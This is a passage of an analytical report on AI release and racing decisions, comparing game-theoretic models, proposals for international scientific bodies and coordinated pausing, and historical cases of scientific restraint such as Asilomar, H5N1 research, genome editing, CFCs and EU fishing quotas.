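Once the test has been run, the company's interests are closer to society's. A model that fails has a 64 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the company would expect to lose about 41 by releasing it, even though it bears only a fifth of the loss. In this example, the difficulty is getting the company to run the test.

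The example leaves out some reasons to test. A company can often repair a model that fails and release it later, and what it learns may help with the next one. The example also leaves out competitors.

### When the decision depends on a rival

Now suppose two companies each have a model ready. The first number in each cell is what Company A gets, and the second is what Company B gets.

| | Company B waits | Company B releases |
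|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if they wait together, but a company that waits alone gets nothing. If Company A thinks Company B will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 4p to A and releasing is worth 2 + p. Waiting is better only when p is above two thirds. Two companies that both want to wait may both release because neither is confident enough that the other will wait.

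Unlike a private warning, a public finding lets each company know that the other has seen it and also has a reason to wait. This may be enough to raise p above two thirds.

If the payoff from releasing alone is 5 instead of 3, a company does better by releasing even if it trusts its rival to wait. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival releases. A finding can then change the outcome only by changing the payoffs. For example, it might convince the companies that an early release would damage them too, which could lower the payoff from releasing alone below 4.

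People disagree about which of these games AI resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between countries as the second game, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each country wants to be more capable than its rival and loses ground if it pauses for safety, so every country chooses less safety than would be best for the world. This result follows largely from the paper's assumption that countries care only about their own and their rival's capabilities, and not about the harm a disaster would do.

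Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, included that cost. They modelled two states that either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field, or pause. Four situations can arise:

- Both states pause, because losing control would be so costly that racing offers them nothing.
- Both race, because each fears the other's head start more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
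- Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

Which situation applies depends mainly on how much harm the states believe a loss of control would do, compared with the value of winning. A scientific body could change that belief. But where the leader pauses and the weaker state races, the same finding may have convinced only one of them.

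Roussel and colleagues assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They based this on AI researchers' survey estimates of how likely very bad outcomes are, which don't measure the risk of this particular race. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The model shows that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but it can't show that the United States and China are in that position now.

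### Racing and pacing over time

A single choice between waiting and releasing also leaves out how companies watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete stop to a maximum. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the level that safety work can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk rises or stays the same as capabilities move further past that level.

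When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. When the risk is high, pacing replaces racing as a stable outcome. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

For two firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

h measures the yearly risk that racing creates, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at full speed. If safety work advances at half the maximum speed and profits would grow by 20 per cent a year, the risk must reach about 10 per cent a year. Even above that level, both firms may keep racing if each expects the other to.

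The firms in the model already know the risk, but real companies have to estimate it. If a scientific body persuaded both companies that the risk is higher than they thought, it could move them from a position where racing is inevitable to one where pacing is possible. This works only for disasters that would hurt the companies themselves, because harm that falls mainly on the public doesn't affect the firms' choices in the model.

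### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Sharing information about rivals can backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race between teams to build AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so it can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster.

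All the teams mind losing to the same degree, which the model calls enmity. An enmity of 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

- 0 if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own
- 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability
- 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities

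A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race can't tell whether cutting safety would let it win, and with these numbers the cut isn't worth the risk. If both teams know that they are close, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The pattern can partly reverse when the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent when everyone knows everything, though complete ignorance is still safest, at 50 per cent.

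Fudenberg and Koh reached a different conclusion about openness. In their model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues gave teams one choice and no chance to respond, so knowing about a rival could only affect how much risk they took. When firms can respond, the same knowledge helps them respond sooner to a rival that speeds up, which discourages it from speeding up in the first place.

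Companies release AI systems repeatedly and watch each other's launches, so their situation is closer to the newer model. A company that expected its next system to give it a decisive lead would be closer to the older one. In both models, the information is about capability. The teams in the 2013 model already know how dangerous it is to cut safety, so it gives no reason to keep findings about danger secret, but it does give a reason to be careful with public rankings that show companies how narrow their lead is.

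### How the main institutional designs compare

A body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would do best on legitimacy. Government representatives approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later. But a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, much too long to help anyone decide whether to release a particular model. The body could still change general estimates of risk, which in the worked example is sometimes enough to make a company test. If governments bargained the estimate down, however, a company might decide not to test.

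Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, doubted that one institution could be inclusive, fast and technically thorough. Their paper, which followed a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held with an Oxford research group, proposed two separate assessments. The UN would spend several years working with governments on a broad report about AI's risks and benefits. Independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing the questions.

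Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the independent report. The network of AI safety institutes had useful expertise but represented few countries. The OECD had the best record of producing such reports, but its members are mostly wealthy countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was more independent of governments but had less reliable funding. The two reports could share experts and joint events, but Pouget and colleagues advised against tying the independent report's publication to the UN process, since a political dispute could then delay both.

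This plan deals with the conflict between speed and legitimacy by having one body write a fast report and another write a slower, more legitimate one. Governments might ignore the fast report because they had no part in it, and the slow one because it is out of date. Sharing experts between the two bodies might help with the first problem. Neither report would involve testing unreleased models, but the paper also suggested trusted intermediaries that could collect confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on.

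In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to make a single UN body faster. Working groups would report every six months and could publish ad hoc reports in between. The public would see preliminary drafts as soon as a working group approved them, before the main expert committee reviewed them. A council of 40 governments could change the wording of the annual report only by a two-thirds majority, so one country could not block the report the way it might under a consensus rule. A government that lost the vote could record its disagreement in a footnote.

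An ad hoc report could arrive in time for a launch, but the working groups would decide by consensus, which could slow them down when a finding was controversial. The groups would also include every credible position. Their reports would reflect uncertainty more accurately as a result, but would also give an official or company reluctant to wait something to quote in favour of going ahead. The group on capabilities and risks would have the option of suggesting thresholds for judging when a model is dangerous, which is the part of the proposal most relevant to release dates. If companies accepted a threshold, each would have a better idea of when its rivals were likely to wait.

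In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, went further and connected test results directly to a halt. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
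4. The developer and outside experts investigate the failure and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause could be voluntary, part of a contract between developers, a condition of using the same auditor, or a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor was a good compromise for the near term and wanted a legal requirement eventually.

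This design changes the two-company game more directly than the others. If releasing alone has a payoff of 5, a contractual penalty of more than 1 would make waiting the better response to a rival that waits. The penalty has to be large enough to stop a developer with a very profitable model from breaking the contract and paying it. Competition law in the United States and the EU may also forbid rivals to agree on a halt. A shared auditor that notified each company separately would reduce the legal risk.

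The scheme also makes mistakes more harmful. If five companies each test a safe model with the 5 per cent error rate from the earlier example, and the errors are independent, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one model wrongly fails. All five companies might then have to stop. A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits, and left open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause. An international scientific body could help define that threshold, even if an auditor or a regulator enforced it.

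### Acting before the evidence is strong

Companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for evidence that only those companies can provide. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They pointed to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for better evidence helped industries delay regulation. They proposed that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for such rules and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do substantially more.

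Asking for information about a model avoids part of the dilemma, because a government can do it without knowing that the model is dangerous. If the danger turns out to be small, the main downside is probably the staff time and paperwork.

Delaying a release on weak evidence is harder to defend. If the chance of an unsafe model in the worked example were 2 per cent instead of 10, releasing now would be worth 86 and testing first 80.7, so a rule requiring the test would leave society worse off. Mistaken warnings also make people less likely to believe later ones. Alaga and Schuett thought the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models had probably contributed to a backlash against warnings of catastrophe. They worried that repeated pauses could do the same.

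How much evidence a government needs depends on the loss from delaying for testing. When that loss is 10, testing is worthwhile for society even if the chance of an unsafe model is only 4 per cent. When it is 50, the chance has to be above about 11 per cent, and officials would need fairly good evidence to tell whether the real figure was 8 or 14 per cent.

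## Historical cases: when scientists slowed a technology

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists throughout the world to stop some of their most promising experiments. The biologists had little evidence of danger and no power over other laboratories, but their colleagues complied. People who want to slow AI often cite this episode. Scientists have since tried to hold back bird flu research and human embryo editing, with mixed results. Governments also used scientific assessments of ozone depletion to phase out chemicals that companies were already selling.

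### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could cut up DNA from different organisms, join the pieces and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. The bacterium they mostly used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so some biologists worried that an escaped strain might spread genes for cancer or for resistance to antibiotics. Participants at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg had already given up an experiment with a monkey tumour virus in 1971, after a colleague telephoned to object.

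Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that could give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself

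They also wanted researchers to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to have a committee write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who agreed to wait knew roughly how long the wait would be.

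Nobody could enforce the request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Few laboratories had mastered the methods, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the crucial experiments, had signed the letter. However, "universally" can only refer to open research, because the Soviet Union had secretly begun to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA before the scientists met, as Cobb recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025).

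About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Almost a third came from outside the United States (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). On the last morning, they voted by a show of hands to end a seven-month pause on some recombinant DNA experiments and to let most of the work continue with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause.

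The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched safeguards to the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
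| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from mammals in bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, bacteria tested for their inability to spread | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |

During the meeting, the scientists realised that they could breed bacteria that would barely survive outside a laboratory, which might make the research safer "by many orders of magnitude". A researcher who wanted to do a riskier experiment could help to develop these strains instead of waiting. Some experiments remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make harmful products.

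The Asilomar conference's proposals for recombinant DNA research were only recommendations until the NIH adopted them. The day after the conference, the agency's new advisory committee adopted the draft as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. On 23 June 1976, the NIH released full guidelines for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that scientists followed them out of professional duty and fear of losing NIH money. Canada and several western European countries also agreed to follow them. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

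It is less clear whether companies had to follow the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine writes that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply. But *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a US government document from the period, states that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research. The government document is probably more reliable on the law, though agencies may have put pressure on companies in other ways.

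The race to make human insulin involved both a breach of the guidelines and a way around them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, began copying the rat insulin gene in January 1977 with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the results and only later destroyed them. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, chose to build an insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying a natural one. The guidelines did not cover artificial genes, so Genentech did not need the high-security laboratory that its rivals did. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in September 1978.

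The NIH eased its guidelines in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no known harm. Some of the precautions had been expensive. Cassata and de Chadarevian note that European governments had paid for a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg that was soon obsolete.

### Bird flu research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 seldom infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, urged the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave key details out of the teams' papers.

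On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed not to create H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals or experiment with live viruses already known to spread among ferrets, according to Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The advisory board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea. Supporters of the pause had partly modelled it on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to a report relayed by CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

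The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted a year. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the researchers extended it for almost eight months before three of its leaders called for it to end. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), the three pointed out that Dutch experts considered an enhanced form of the second-highest level of laboratory containment adequate. Canada required the highest level. If the researchers had waited for every country to agree on one standard, the pause might have lasted much longer.

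Researchers who had paused work on modified H5N1 viruses ended their moratorium in January 2013, because some countries had settled their safety rules and others were close. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that the NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government to finish its funding rules. Both had led the pause and wanted to resume, so the difference in timing came from their funding, not their views about the risk.

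Critics thought too little had changed during the year. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had compared the risks with the benefits. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that such an assessment was still missing, although it thought the pause had brought more scrutiny of safety precautions and of researchers' claims about public health. In March 2012, the advisory board had reversed its advice about the papers. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's in full, but six of its 18 members opposed publishing some details of Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full in May and June.

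The US government imposed a stricter pause in October 2014 after a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) allowed officials to exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

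The effect on projects already running depended on their type of funding. The Department of Health and Human Services stopped work under government contracts but only asked scientists with grants, and those without federal money, to pause. The government promised to keep the restriction until it had adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) then replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals.

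### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it realistic to alter the genes of human embryos. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to their children. In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They supported continued laboratory research.

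Some of the people involved in the 2015 summit on human gene editing had also organised the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research. According to *Trust in Science*, these scientists treated Asilomar as the original discussion of the same problem, and it became a powerful precedent because many people saw it as a success. But in 1975 the NIH could quickly turn the scientists' conclusions into conditions for its grants, while the organisers of the 2015 summit had to rely on separate national rules. Many countries banned heritable gene editing outright, while China prohibited it in 2003 guidelines that carried no clear criminal penalty.

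In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison after finding that he had forged ethics documents and sought fame and profit.

He Jiankui knew about the summit's statement but could find an argument for ignoring it. In 2017, a committee of the US academies had described conditions under which clinical trials might be acceptable, and he claimed that his work met them. The condition of broad agreement in society was also vague, since nobody had decided who would judge when it had been met. He stood to gain a great deal from being first. He had raised much of the money himself, so no public funder reviewed the project. Several American scientists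 knew of his plans beforehand, but they had no international body to report him to.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing. They wanted each government to promise not to allow the procedure for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted others. This would have shifted responsibility from individual scientists to governments, but governments did not agree on a joint moratorium.

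In 2020, an international commission of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society advised against any pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could edit embryos precisely and reliably. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. It also proposed a standing international panel to assess the science and a way for people to report suspected violations. Each country would still make the final decision.

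Scientists' restraint on heritable genome editing did not prevent the births of three edited children, but the practice had not visibly spread by March 2023, when the organisers of a third summit called it "unacceptable at this time". We know about the violation because He Jiankui announced it himself. Someone who wanted a healthy child more than a scientific reputation would have had good reason to keep it secret.

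### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Companies used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

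The treaty required developed countries to freeze their production and use of the main CFCs and then halve them by the late 1990s. The negotiators expected both the science and the technology to change, so they included a procedure for revising the limits:

1. At least every four years, the treaty's members review the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence.
2. At least a year before each review, they set up panels of experts to prepare that evidence.
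3. Any member can then propose an adjustment, and the others receive the text at least six months before they meet.
4. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries.
5. The adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

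This shortcut applies only to chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, and each country can decide whether to ratify it.

The members used the procedure almost immediately. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen two years later, they brought the date forward to 1996, with a few exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010.

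The atmospheric scientists had shown that a 50 per cent cut would let chlorine continue to build up. In 1989, the technical panel concluded that countries could eliminate nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000. Many of its members were engineers from the companies that used CFCs, so a government that wanted a slower timetable had to argue with industry's own experts. These engineers knew which uses had alternatives. Electronics manufacturers, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them in ways that left nothing to clean.

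Substitutes also changed what the manufacturers wanted. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It was developing more expensive replacement gases, which customers had little reason to buy while CFCs remained legal. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well.

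The treaty's members can enforce its limits in ways that the biologists could not. They restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund pays many of developing countries' compliance costs. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

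### Why restraint held in some cases

The table compares the conditions in each case.

| Case | Who could break the restraint | How others would find out | Commercial stakes | Funders' control | Treaty ready to use the science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Publications and word of mouth | Low at first, but rising quickly | Strong over universities, weak over companies | None for civilian research |
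| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | A few specialised laboratories | Publications | Low | Strong over work the NIH paid for | None |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Federally funded laboratories | Grant applications and reports | Low | Strong, especially over contracts | None |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | An announcement or an informant | Moderate | Weak when the money is private | None |
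| CFCs | A few large producers and some illegal ones | Air samples, production and trade data | High | None | Montreal Protocol |

Funding explains several of the differences within cases. It determined when Fouchier and Kawaoka could restart, and it helps explain why He could work without outside review. It also made the Asilomar rules much harder for a university to ignore than for Genentech. A funder can act quickly because it needs no new law, but it has power only over those it funds.

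The number of people who have to cooperate matters for the same reason as in the two-company game described earlier. When only a few laboratories could do an experiment and their leaders had publicly promised not to, each laboratory could be fairly confident that the others were waiting. But having few laboratories is not always enough to create this confidence. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague's suspicion that the Americans were creating a "closed shop" by continuing to develop the technique while persuading everyone else not to take it up.

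CFCs were worth far more money than any of the research that biologists paused, yet governments phased them out. Restraint is possible despite high commercial stakes if companies have something else to sell and their competitors face the same rules. But the treaty came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the phase-out in developed countries took another nine. The biologists' letter took effect within weeks, although the pause covered only a few experiments and lasted seven months.

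Rules can have unexpected effects when they apply to a method instead of a result. Genentech synthesized its insulin gene partly because the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA restricted copying natural genes. An AI rule that applies above a certain amount of training computation could similarly encourage companies to reach the same capability with less computation.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

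Historians have qualified the story of scientists who put safety before their careers. The organisers chose which risks to discuss, and David Baltimore, one of the signatories of the 1974 letter, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. A working group wrote a statement calling for an international treaty against military uses, but the organisers left it out of the conference's conclusions. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. The Soviet programme suggests that voluntary restraint was least adequate for biological weapons.

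The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this agreement between states with the meeting, which individual scientists organised. States could make promises about their military laboratories that biologists could not. However, the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after joining.

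The organisers also left out people who questioned whether scientists should decide at all. They did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent a letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. Sydney Brenner, one of the conference's organisers, said that most people "just read and threw away" the group's contribution. He also noticed that older scientists did most of the talking and the graduate students stayed quiet.

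Some participants had interests that others did not know about. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. According to Yi, Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would distract people from safety. When another scientist asked Cohen about it at the conference, he refused to discuss it. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that the scientists feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They may have sincerely worried about the hazards and also wanted to write the rules before anyone else did.

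The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in under four days. A conference that included the military, the public and patent lawyers might have produced no containment rules. But local residents, environmental groups and members of Congress took up the excluded questions within two years, and the NIH eventually added members of the public to its committee. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had doubted that these members could assess the technology but later thought they had helped calm the dispute.

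### How far the cases apply to AI

People concerned about AI have drawn on these cases for at least a decade. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) presents Asilomar as a successful moratorium and cites a 2015 study by the researcher Katja Grace, who compared the biologists' concerns with worries about AI. She found that both involved new risks that were hard to reason about. The Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar in 2017, and its 2023 letter calling for an AI pause cited germline modification and gain-of-function research as precedents.

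Others are more sceptical about leaving safety to researchers. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* draws on interviews with scientists in several fields. An AI expert described a tension between giving experts control and putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". One interviewee thought self-governance was "the only thing that seems to be happening" in AI. In gene synthesis, a consortium of companies had agreed on voluntary rules, but it covered only about 80 per cent of orders, so a customer its members refused might still find another supplier.

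The strongest objection to the comparison is that private companies develop frontier AI. In the 1970s, the NIH funded most American research on recombinant DNA and could threaten to withdraw the money. Investors and customers pay for frontier models, and they usually want them sooner. The biologists also paused before anyone had a product. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the technique had "as yet" no practical application. AI companies would be delaying their main source of income. Once biology became commercial, Genentech found a way around the guidelines within two years.

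Cloud providers and investors, on whom AI companies still depend, could take on part of the funder's role by writing a safety standard into their contracts. When colleagues criticised Stanford's patent, Cohen said the university intended to do something similar by requiring companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. But Stanford stood to earn money from its licences, and an investor profits if the model sells, so neither would be as independent as a public funder with no stake in the product.

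Ozone is a closer match to AI in one respect, since it involved large competing companies. The ozone treaty also gave the scientific panels a place to report their findings. But the UN's AI panel has no treaty behind it, and even the EU's qualified alert does not automatically change any limit. A more capable model also has no obvious substitute. A company could sell a weaker model or restrict access to the new one, but customers who wanted the extra capability might go to a competitor.

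Rivals could check whether a company had kept a promise to delay launching a model, because launches are public. They could not see whether it was using the model internally or training the next one. No remote method such as air sampling would reveal this, so an agreement on development would need inspectors or embedded evaluators.

AI agreements could raise similar suspicions about who benefits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholars' comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, including lessons from the Baruch Plan. This 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy failed while only the United States had the bomb. Scholars take it as a warning against AI agreements that would make one side's lead permanent. If American companies proposed a pause to their Chinese competitors, it could look much like the "closed shop" that worried European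 biologists.

A few famous cases cannot establish how often scientists succeed in slowing a technology. People remember Asilomar because researchers complied, but in less familiar cases they did not. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their research on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a French team published its results that spring. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a related warning from Zaidi and Dafoe about drawing conclusions from a single case and from a historical record that may be biased. Violations that stay secret make the bias worse, since historians can count only those that someone discovered.

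The cases are not independent. The bird flu researchers copied the moratorium of 1974, and Berg took part in the debates about both recombinant DNA and genome editing. We also can't tell which conditions mattered most, because there are so few cases and several conditions changed at once. The ozone case combined a treaty, substitutes and measurable violations, and no case has only one of these.

The cases also cannot show how much harm the delays prevented. Experiments with recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many biologists had feared, so the pause may have been unnecessary, although biologists could not have known that in 1974. The ozone case gives better evidence of a benefit, because scientists could measure the decline of the chemicals in the atmosphere. But CFCs had already been on sale for decades. None of the four cases involved scientists holding back a finished product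 that a company was about to launch.

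## Statistics and experiments on whether officials follow expert advice

To measure how often officials follow scientific advice, researchers need to study routine decisions rather than famous cases. European fisheries ministers receive scientific advice on dozens of fish stocks every year and then set a legal catch limit for each, so researchers can compare the recommended catch with the legal limit in many cases. Researchers can also run experiments in which they choose at random who receives the advice.

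### European fishing quotas

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) is a scientific organisation of governments around the North Atlantic. It recommends a maximum catch for each fish stock. The European Commission then proposes legal limits, and ministers from the member states settle them in about three days of closed negotiations.

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared about 1,500 catch limits for 2001 to 2015 with ICES's advice. Ministers set around seven in ten of the limits above the advised level. Overall, they allowed 20 per cent more fish than ICES had recommended, an excess of about 470,000 tonnes a year.

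Between 2001 and 2015, the share of limits that ministers set above the scientists' advice stayed about the same, but the excess fell from 33 per cent to 7 per cent.

Ministers strayed furthest from the advice where it called for the largest cuts. ICES's advice would have cut Spanish and Portuguese quotas by nearly a quarter in an average year, and those two countries ended up with quotas 37 per cent above the advised level. The problem partly perpetuates itself, because an overfished stock doesn't recover and the scientists have to recommend another cut the next year. Carpenter and colleagues also cite an older study, which found that ministers between 1984 and 1992 followed the advice well only when it called for small changes.

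In 2013, the EU set a legal deadline for reducing fishing to a level that would allow the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely. The deadline was 2015 where possible and 2020 at the latest for every stock. Governments could use the later date only if faster cuts would seriously endanger their fishing fleets.

Ministers missed the deadline. The New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2020) counted 68 of 136 comparable catch limits above the scientific advice for 2020. The foundation, a British think tank where Carpenter worked, found that ministers had published no evidence of economic hardship to justify the delay. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, put the share of limits above the advice in the Northeast Atlantic at 46 per cent in *Recommendations for the European Commission and the EU Council* (2020) and 48 per cent in *EU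 Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice*. Almost half of the limits that the Commission proposed for 2020, before the ministers met, were also above the advice.

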